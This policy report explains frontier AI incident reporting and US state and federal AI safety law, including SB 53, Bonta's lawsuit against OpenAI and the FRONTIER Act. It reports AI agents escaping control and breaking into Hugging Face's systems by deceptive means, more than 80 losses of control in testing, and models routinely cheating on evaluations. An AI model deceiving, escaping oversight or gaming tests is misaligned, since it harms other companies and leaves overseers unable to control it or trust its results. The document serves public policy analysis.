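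The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. This duty also generally applies to harm that has already happened, but the harm can include a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights or serious damage to property, with no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance gives them five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified, though it is less clear how far the duty covers a model that is not yet on the European market. The EU had also not begun to enforce the duty in July. Arnold and Llerena point out that the act allows European officials to share confidential information with countries that sign confidentiality agreements. With such an agreement,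 the US government could learn about an accident at a San Francisco company from European officials.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, writing that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The technology blogger Goryachev reports that OpenAI gave its own July incident as the reason for the request and described its approach as "reverse federalism," which relies on state law because there is no federal AI safety statute.

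The request came about a week before the legislature's session ended on August 31, so it had almost no chance of changing the law in 2026. But legislators who wanted a stricter law gained a useful ally for the following year.

OpenAI also had a self-interested reason to want a broader mandate. Arnold and Llerena observe that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that disclose attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures as of July, though the others' silence didn't mean they had none. Meta later disclosed incidents too. A legal duty would make OpenAI's competitors disclose their incidents on the same terms, which is also a good argument for the duty.

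### Why California sued under older laws

In August, a group of state attorneys general invoked existing laws in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writing that the company "may have violated State and federal law, including consumer protection and data-privacy statutes," according to City & State PA (2026). The coalition comprised 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

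California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. He subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court.

The title page of the complaint cites two bodies of law, neither of which mentions AI. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as when a factory pollutes a town's air. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, breaks the unfair competition claim into three accusations:

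- OpenAI created a public nuisance;
- it made misleading statements about safety, and its agents got into other companies' systems by deceptive means;
- it unfairly developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk.

SB 53 does not appear on the title page or in the state's introduction to its case. Bonta could still use it to support the claim of unlawful conduct, since the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes. But SB 53 is a poor fit for his main grievance, that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly. SB 53 sets no standard for how securely a company must run its tests, and Cal OES had already said the attack was not reportable.

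Some of the accusations resemble violations of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. To win under SB 53, Bonta would have to show that the policies OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its published framework, or that its allegedly misleading statements concerned catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The Unfair Competition Law lets him sue over misleading statements about ordinary security.

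The older laws also offer broader remedies. Under SB 53, Bonta could seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. In this case he wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it counted 100,000 misled customers, they would owe $500 million.

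Bonta's investigation has already produced information that the reporting law did not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted documents, and of refusing to give details of the full set of incidents.

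OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. OpenAI's publication of the METR and Redwood report supports part of Pusateri's account, but the company also set limits on that investigation, which is consistent with part of Bonta's complaint.

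Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, whereas only the attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53. In November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking court orders rather than money (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

The Federal Trade Commission has comparable powers. It can issue subpoenas and act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. These powers come from existing general laws and let officials demand far more than a short incident report. But officials have to know about an incident before they can investigate it. Bonta could ask about the attack on Hugging Face because the two companies had announced it.

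### Whether developers should report near misses

The attack was a real break-in for Hugging Face, but under SB 53 it looks more like a near miss, an event that could have led to a catastrophe but didn't. The main argument for reporting near misses is that officials will learn about an actual catastrophe without a report. If a model helps kill more than 50 people, the government will hear about it from hospitals and the police. A report is most useful earlier, while the failure can still be corrected.

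Arnold and Llerena also object that, under SB 53, a developer must decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows whether to report. Answering those questions would often require an investigation. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. The attack on Hugging Face would qualify on all three grounds.

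The opposing argument is that officials would receive more reports than they could review. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks, and the nonprofits' complaint refers to reports that developers were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. If five developers each reported 3,000 events a year and an official spent two working days on each, the state would need about 120 full-time staff. Legislative staff expected all of Cal OES's new work under SB 53 to cost a few million dollars a year, which would pay for only a fraction of those employees. With a smaller staff, a report of a serious event could go unread among thousands about models cheating on programming tests.

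That is a good reason to choose the trigger carefully, but it doesn't justify waiting for an injury. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control is more manageable. If five developers each reported 100 a year, four officials could spend two days on each report. The state could narrow the duty further by requiring a prompt report only when an agent enters a system outside the company without permission. Developers would then count other misbehavior in the quarterly summaries. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reporting for many of these events, with a brief notice first if a full report would distract engineers from stopping an attack.

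A broad duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that barely monitors them, and may then face more lawsuits. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports. Another model is aviation, where NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots, and the regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. A similar rule for AI would have to exclude reckless conduct, or a company could escape punishment for a careless test by reporting it promptly.

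However broadly a law defines reportable incidents, a developer can't report one it hasn't noticed. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its reporting period could not have started until Hugging Face contacted it. Hugging Face could have reported the attack to Cal OES, but the agency is required to review only developers' reports. Requiring it to review victims' reports too would be an easy improvement.

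## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

California can close the gaps exposed by the Hugging Face attack only if federal law lets it regulate frontier developers. Since 2025, the Trump administration and Republican leaders in Congress have repeatedly tried to stop states from doing so, but they have not yet overridden any of the three frontier safety laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Tene estimates in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that this moratorium would have halted more than 1,000 bills then before state legislatures. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while the Senate was still considering the moratorium.

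A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but Senate rules exclude provisions that have little to do with federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains. In the final drafts, a state that accepted any of the new money would have risked its existing broadband funding if it regulated AI.

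Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium a top priority and that the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it. But The Markup (2025) reported that a handful of Republicans thought it would let deepfake videos spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights. Democrats were united against the measure, so those few Republicans were enough to defeat it.

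Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. The compromise would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, according to Inside Privacy. She then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

The 99 votes to remove the moratorium overstate the opposition. Even Cruz voted to remove it, presumably because he knew he had lost. The vote showed that a ban with no federal rules behind it could not pass, but many of the 99 senators were still willing to preempt state law in some other form.

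Republicans tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding the preemption language to the annual defense bill. Party leaders left it out in early December after members of both parties objected.

### The December 2025 executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directs agencies to act against state AI laws until Congress creates that standard.

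| Section | Instruction | Deadline | Effect without Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The attorney general sets up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws | January 10, 2026 | The task force can sue, but only a court can block a law |
| 4 | The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | None directly, though the list guides lawsuits and funding decisions |
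| 5 | Agencies look for grants they can withhold from states with such laws | March 11 for broadband, none for other grants | Financial pressure, which states can challenge in court |
| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a reporting standard that would preempt state ones | 90 days after the Commerce list appears | Probably none, because the FCC seems to lack the authority |
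| 7 | The Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deception overrides state laws that alter truthful AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | A policy statement alone preempts nothing |
| 8 | White House advisers draft a law for Congress | None | None |

Under Section 8, the advisers may not propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centers and other computing infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions don't include frontier safety laws, though the advisers may add other topics. The exceptions apply only to the draft legislation, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law, and an agency could still withhold money because of one.

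The administration's view of SB 53 was clearer in a leaked November draft of the order, which criticized the law by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion." The final order omits both passages and names only a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. Bullock (2025) thought this change made federal action against SB 53 "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain" (*Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*).

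### How well the order would hold up in court

The order's main constitutional argument concerns the dormant commerce clause, a limit on state laws that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over trade between states. Under this doctrine, states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, even when Congress has passed no relevant law.

SB 53 applies the same rules to developers from every state, and several of the companies with the heaviest duties have their headquarters in California, so it does not discriminate against out-of-state companies in the usual sense. The Justice Department would therefore need to rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court decision that lets courts strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

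The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that laws like the RAISE Act fail this test because they are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock replies that legislators should make that judgment. He cites *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, in which the Supreme Court in 2023 rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most pork sold there comes from other states. The *Pike* court also acknowledged that states have long regulated safety. Bullock's reading seems right, at least for laws that mostly require companies to publish and file documents.

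Free speech may be a more serious problem for these laws. Section 4 asks the Commerce Department to identify laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the three frontier laws mostly require disclosure. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and other disputed content. A state could argue that a bioweapons test result is a fact about a product, whereas a definition of hate speech is a political opinion. A court might find that argument harder to accept for a framework, because a company must explain in it which risks it considers unacceptable.

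The FCC has a much weaker legal case for preempting state AI laws. It regulates telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption whom Bullock quotes, calls the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility."

Bullock considers the funding threat the part of the order most likely to influence states. Congress created a $42.45 billion broadband program in 2021, and more than $21 billion of that may remain for uses other than building networks. Split evenly among the 56 states and territories in the program, the $21 billion would be about $375 million each. Other discretionary grants to state and local governments total more than $250 billion a year.

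States would argue that Congress never authorized agencies to use broadband money to punish states for their AI laws. They could cite a November 2025 precedent, in which a federal court in Rhode Island struck down the Transportation Department's attempt to condition grants on cooperation with immigration enforcement. But the broadband statute strongly favors the government, since it generally lets courts overturn the Commerce Department's decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock thinks nobody can predict the result. A state might also give in to avoid waiting years for its money.

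### What the task force has done

The attorney general created the task force in a memo dated January 9, 2026, according to S&P Global. In February, Republican Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York urged the Commerce Department to put the RAISE Act on its list. The department missed the March deadline, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the list was still unpublished after the Justice Department's first court action in late April. The delay held up the FCC, whose 90 days start only when the list is published.

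As far as is publicly known, the task force has not sued over the California, New York or Illinois frontier AI laws, so no court has ruled on a federal challenge to any of them. The order has not changed companies' obligations under these laws.

The Justice Department has instead joined disputes over other kinds of AI law. On April 24 it moved to join a lawsuit that xAI had filed against Colorado 15 days earlier. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) calls this the department's first intervention against a state AI regulation. The Colorado law covered algorithms used in areas such as mortgage lending, college admissions and hiring. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to guard against unintended racial and other disparities while exempting efforts to increase diversity.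 That argument would not work against SB 53, which does not regulate disparities or diversity efforts. The department's announcement did not mention the task force.

In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without becoming a party to the case (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). In November the Justice Department created a second task force, separate from the one the order set up to challenge state laws, to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

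The choice of cases suggests that the administration objects more to rules it considers ideological than to safety reporting requirements. It may also have avoided the frontier laws because it expected to lose, or because the largest developers have come to accept them. xAI had already sued in Colorado and Minnesota, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law.

### The March 2026 recommendations

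In March 2026, the White House released the legislative recommendations that section 8 called for. CSIS describes them as a "lean document" with seven parts, one of which asks Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws, including future ones. The administration also asked for legislation on children, intellectual property and free speech, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, a June 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

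The recommendations have no legal force, but they gave sympathetic members of Congress a starting point for a bill. Because senators had already rejected preemption without federal rules, any bill also had to specify developers' obligations to the federal government. The House bills of 2026 tried to do this.

### The argument over one national rule

Developers sell the same model across the country and can't easily make a separate version for each state. The December order argues that 50 sets of rules would raise costs, especially for startups, and weaken the United States against foreign rivals. Another objection is that a state's law can affect people who had no vote on it. If California makes a company change a model, people in Texas get the changed model too.

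The cost argument is fairly weak against the existing frontier laws, which exempt startups from most of their requirements. A large developer must pay for the Illinois audit, but it can write one framework for all three states and meet every incident-reporting deadline by following the shortest one. None of the three laws forbids anything that another requires.

Supporters of a national rule can reply that this may not last. New York's office can write further rules, and other states may add their own. If one state required a bioweapons test with human volunteers and another required one with automated grading, a developer would have to pay for both. If one state required developers to publish test details that another required them to keep secret, they could not obey both laws. Congress would be wise to settle such conflicts through a federal law with real duties rather than a moratorium.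 Bullock complains that advocates often use "federal framework" as a euphemism for preemption alone.

The simplest argument for state action is that Congress has not acted, though state officials often want it to. A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress in September 2026 to set up a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). They can support a federal law without agreeing to give up state laws.

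CSIS adds that states can test designs for Congress. The heaviest proposals, such as SB 1047, failed, while lighter ones that resembled industry practice became law. This is evidence of which designs legislators and governors will accept, but much weaker evidence of which ones prevent harm. Three laws with nearly the same text also test only a narrow range of designs, and the costs fall on a national market.

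Even so, the state experiment has already produced a useful result. The July attack exposed a gap in SB 53's definition of an incident, and California, New York and Illinois can each try a different fix. If Congress had copied SB 53 into a preemptive federal law in 2025, the law would have had the same gap, and only Congress could have fixed it. Results from Illinois should also show within a few years whether annual audits find anything.

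A federal law could do things that states can't do well, such as sharing classified knowledge about weapons with the people who test models. Congress could get most of these benefits by setting a national minimum and letting states go further. Companies would face less uniform rules than under a single federal standard, so the choice depends on how quickly Congress is likely to update that standard. Its record on AI safety so far is a reason to keep the states involved.

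Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, is more optimistic about Washington. He expects the Congress elected in November to want heavy regulation and the president to resist it, and he thinks they could compromise on a light federal rule.

### What the threat changed in the states

The clearest effect was in Utah, where Republican state representative Doug Fiefia sponsored HB 286. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and would have protected whistleblowers. PYMNTS compares it to the RAISE Act and reports that it had unanimous support in committee. It would have made Utah the first Republican-led state with a frontier safety law.

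On February 12, 2026, the White House sent the leader of Utah's Senate a one-sentence memo calling HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda" (White House, *Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026). Days later, the Republican majority leader in the Utah House moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026).

Fiefia blamed the White House's intervention in an interview for NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). He has a stake in the matter, but the timing and the earlier unanimous vote support his account. The memo did not mention lawsuits or federal money, so the pressure was probably more political than legal. A Republican legislature had reasons to avoid a public fight with a Republican president.

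The case also shows that the order's exception for child safety gives states little protection. The White House opposed HB 286 even though it included safeguards for children. Narrower Utah bills on deepfakes and companion chatbots kept advancing (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*).

Some Republicans objected to the pressure. Governor Spencer Cox argued that states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). In a joint letter quoted by Mintz (2026), Republican state lawmakers protested attempts to make Utah and other states abandon bills on the risks from leading AI labs.

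Colorado is a more doubtful example because it might well have repealed its discrimination law without any federal pressure. According to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), the state had repealed the law by July, after the Justice Department had joined the case against it. But Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had long disliked the law and had supported federal preemption partly to get rid of it.

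The states that passed frontier laws seem to have ignored the federal threat. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order. She weakened it, but cited its vagueness rather than the federal threat. Illinois passed SB 315 in May with many Republican votes. "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent," its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) identifies California as the state with the most AI regulations since 2016. California kept SB 53 and added laws on independent verification.

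State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit. That count covers all AI bills, and it doesn't measure how many frontier AI bills legislators never wrote because they feared a veto, a lawsuit or a call from federal officials. Frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still at an early stage in June, but there is no public sign that federal pressure was the reason.

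The federal campaign probably prevented one frontier safety law, in Utah, and had no visible effect on the three that passed. Bullock had expected roughly this split, because small conservative states need federal money more and have less political reason to fight Trump. One failed bill is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that federal pressure works best where the president's party controls the legislature. That could keep frontier laws confined to Democratic states.

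## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Under the failed moratorium of 2025, states would have given up their AI laws and received no federal safety rules in return. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, published a draft statute that year under which frontier developers would have federal disclosure duties and states would lose some of their power to regulate AI. In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote two proposals along those lines. Their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would have limited state law broadly for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would limit it more narrowly but permanently.

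### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan released the draft on June 4 with two other members from each party. Much of the 269-page draft had nothing to do with frontier safety. One provision would have made employers disclose in layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor in the job cuts.

The safety provisions were based on California's SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish and follow safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists several additions. Federally licensed outside organizations would have judged whether each large developer's framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it. Employees and contractors who suffered retaliation for reporting violations could have recovered double their lost pay. Fines could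 have reached $1 million a day.

CAISI would have run the system with a budget of up to $100 million a year. Trahan's office puts the center's current appropriation at $15 million in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). States would have lost the power to write their own rules, but their attorneys general could have chosen to receive the confidential reports and could have sued developers under the federal rules.

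The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and preempt a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. Roll Call pointed out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing and preempting a law. In practice, "federalize" meant that the draft included a federal substitute for the state law. For watermarking, it offered only voluntary standards.

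Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, also opposed preemption, calling it a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts."

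The draft met Steinhauser's standard reasonably well on catastrophic risk, because it went further than any of the three state laws. It did badly on every other aspect of model development. For example, it could have preempted a state law against training models on photographs of children, even though it had no rule on the subject.

### What changed in seven weeks

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with the same four colleagues. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the broader June framework, but the sponsors had changed most of the safety provisions.

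| Provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | More than $500 million in revenue | Tests of both revenue and AI spending |
| Assessment by a licensed verifier | All large developers | Only the very largest |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders to suspend a model | None in the sponsors' summary | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | None |
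| Agency in charge | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized | A new under secretary of commerce, with no money authorized |
| State laws preempted | Any aimed at model development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| End of preemption | After three years | None |

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the draft, came to support the bill because of its narrower preemption, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less favorable.

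Critics on the forum LessWrong noticed that the new bill leaves out parts of the earlier draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the draft's whistleblower title its "best-thought-out provision." Under the new bill, an employee could report an incident to the government through a confidential channel, but nothing in the bill would stop the employer from firing that person for it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill creates the new under secretary in a definition and never mentions CAISI. The bill lets the office charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could fund the rest later, but until then the office would have no budget of its own, and it would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days.

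### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. The financial tests cover the preceding 36 months and include a developer's affiliates.

| Tier | Test | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
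| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Framework, annual compliance audit, registration, and summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A startup that has trained a frontier model, earned $60 million over the past three years and spent $1.2 billion on AI development would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. Under California's SB 53, it would not have to write a framework or face a fine, because the only test is whether revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The federal test fits this case better, because a company with $1.2 billion to spend can afford to write a framework.

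A profitable software company with a frontier model could get the opposite result. If it earned $600 million last year and spent $700 million on AI over three years, California would treat it as a large developer, but the FRONTIER Act would not. The federal bill would also exempt a laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had nothing to sell yet, because it covers only developers that meet both thresholds. This gap is strange because the bill covers the internal use of unreleased models. The under secretary could not close the gap, because the bill lets the office raise the thresholds but not lower them.

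### Frameworks, reports and audits

Large developers would have to write and publish their own frameworks within a year of enactment. The topics closely follow California's, but the under secretary would also set minimum requirements for the contents and review those requirements every year. The office could require a company to name its bioweapons test and the result that would stop a release, which Cal OES has no power to do.

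Any frontier developer that broke the reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that filed an incident report ten days late could be fined up to about $10 million. Smaller frontier developers would face the same fines, whereas SB 53 sets none for them.

The FRONTIER Act is weaker on false statements than California's SB 53, which bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The federal bill bans only knowing falsehoods in transparency reports, so this provision would not cover a false claim in a company's blog post or framework.

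The annual audit closely copies the one in Illinois. Large developers would also have to register every year and would owe $10,000 for each day without a current filing, ten times the penalty in New York.

### Licensed verifiers

A company with a weak framework could still pass a compliance audit, so the bill would also require each very large developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the under secretary. To get a license, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing the tests and methods it would use.

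The IVO would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe involving it would cost $2 trillion. If the chance of the catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be

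$2 trillion × 0.001 = $2 billion,

and the model would pass. At 1 in 50, the expected loss would be $40 billion and it would fail. The two sides balance at 1 in 100.

Nobody can currently estimate such a probability precisely enough to tell those cases apart, so the verdict would depend heavily on the IVO's assumptions. The definition also sets no upper limit on risk, so a sufficiently profitable or useful model could pass with a chance of disaster that most people would reject. The people who bore that risk might not be the ones who received the benefits.

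IVOs would report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. If an IVO delivered a critical report on March 1, the developer would have until March 15 to describe its response. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion of that response. By March 31 the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

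The bill does not expressly require a developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. Its penalties cover failures such as not hiring an IVO, withholding records or filing a misleading response. A developer that openly rejected a recommendation might face no penalty unless the under secretary's regulations required corrective action. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. For shortcomings that posed no such risk, the main pressure on the developer would be publicity.

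The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. An injured person would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection would make it easier for small firms to enter the business, since one such lawsuit could bankrupt them, but it would also remove a reason to be careful. The main check on IVOs would be the under secretary's power to revoke the license of one whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

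OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that raises a similar difficulty about methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint as evaluations of severe risks, transparency reports that readers can compare, third-party audits and a "procurement gate," which would presumably make government contracts depend on compliance. The institute, a think tank, objects that these requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. It describes the blueprint, which reads like a list of obligations, as a sequence of steps with "unstated prerequisites."

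The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this objection. The duty to hire an IVO would not begin until a year after the under secretary had licensed one with room for clients, and each applicant would have to propose its methods before getting a license. But the bill doesn't guarantee that good methods will exist by then, and an under secretary who felt pressure to start could license organizations with poor ones.

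### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." The secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

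Suppose the secretary learned that the company with the virus problem was about to release its model, and served a provisional order on June 1. The company would have until June 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asked on that day, the secretary would have until July 11 to decide, and would have to show adequate evidence. The provisional order would lapse on July 16 unless the secretary had issued a final one. A final order issued on July 16 would last until October 14.

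The company could generally challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. It could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Violating either order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

These restrictions would be much shorter than the open-ended ban in Romney's 2024 bill, and the secretary would have to keep justifying them. But the trigger is looser than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material *risk* of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that poses such a risk today meets the definition, even if any disaster is years away. A court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but the sponsors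 could make this clear by requiring that the *harm* be imminent.

In return, developers would be assured that no federal official, including the president, could restrict a model in any other way on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out informal demands that a company withdraw a dangerous model, unless officials gave a different reason.

The secretary would also have to find out in time. The bill does not require developers to give notice before a release, and they may publish their transparency reports on release day. A developer that also published its model's weights that day could comply with every reporting duty, yet officials would be unable to recall the model. For very large developers, the IVO might give an earlier warning.

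### Two federal definitions of an incident

The bill lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53, but it drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them. Any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights would count, as would any loss of control. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the escape of its agents in July, whether or not they had deceived the company.

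The 72 hours would start once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The under secretary could also require more details than the date and short description that California requires. But the bill does not define "loss of control," which could mean anything from hundreds of agents attacking another company to one agent opening a file without permission. Regulators would need to define the term quickly to keep developers from submitting too many trivial reports and from omitting incidents they would rather not disclose.

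The attack was in the news when the sponsors introduced the bill. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called it the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Under the bill, though, incident reports would go to the government in confidence. Congress would receive anonymous, aggregated information once a year, starting by January 2028. The public would still depend on the developer or the victim to announce an attack.

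The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give developers of covered models seven days to report a much longer list of events. The commerce secretary would decide which models are covered, mainly by their capabilities. The bill does not require frameworks or audits, and it does not preempt state frontier laws.

| Event, with nobody hurt | California | FRONTIER Act | Moran's bill |
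|---|---|---|---|
| Spies steal a model's weights | No report | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Spies come close to stealing the weights but fail | No report | No report | 7 days |
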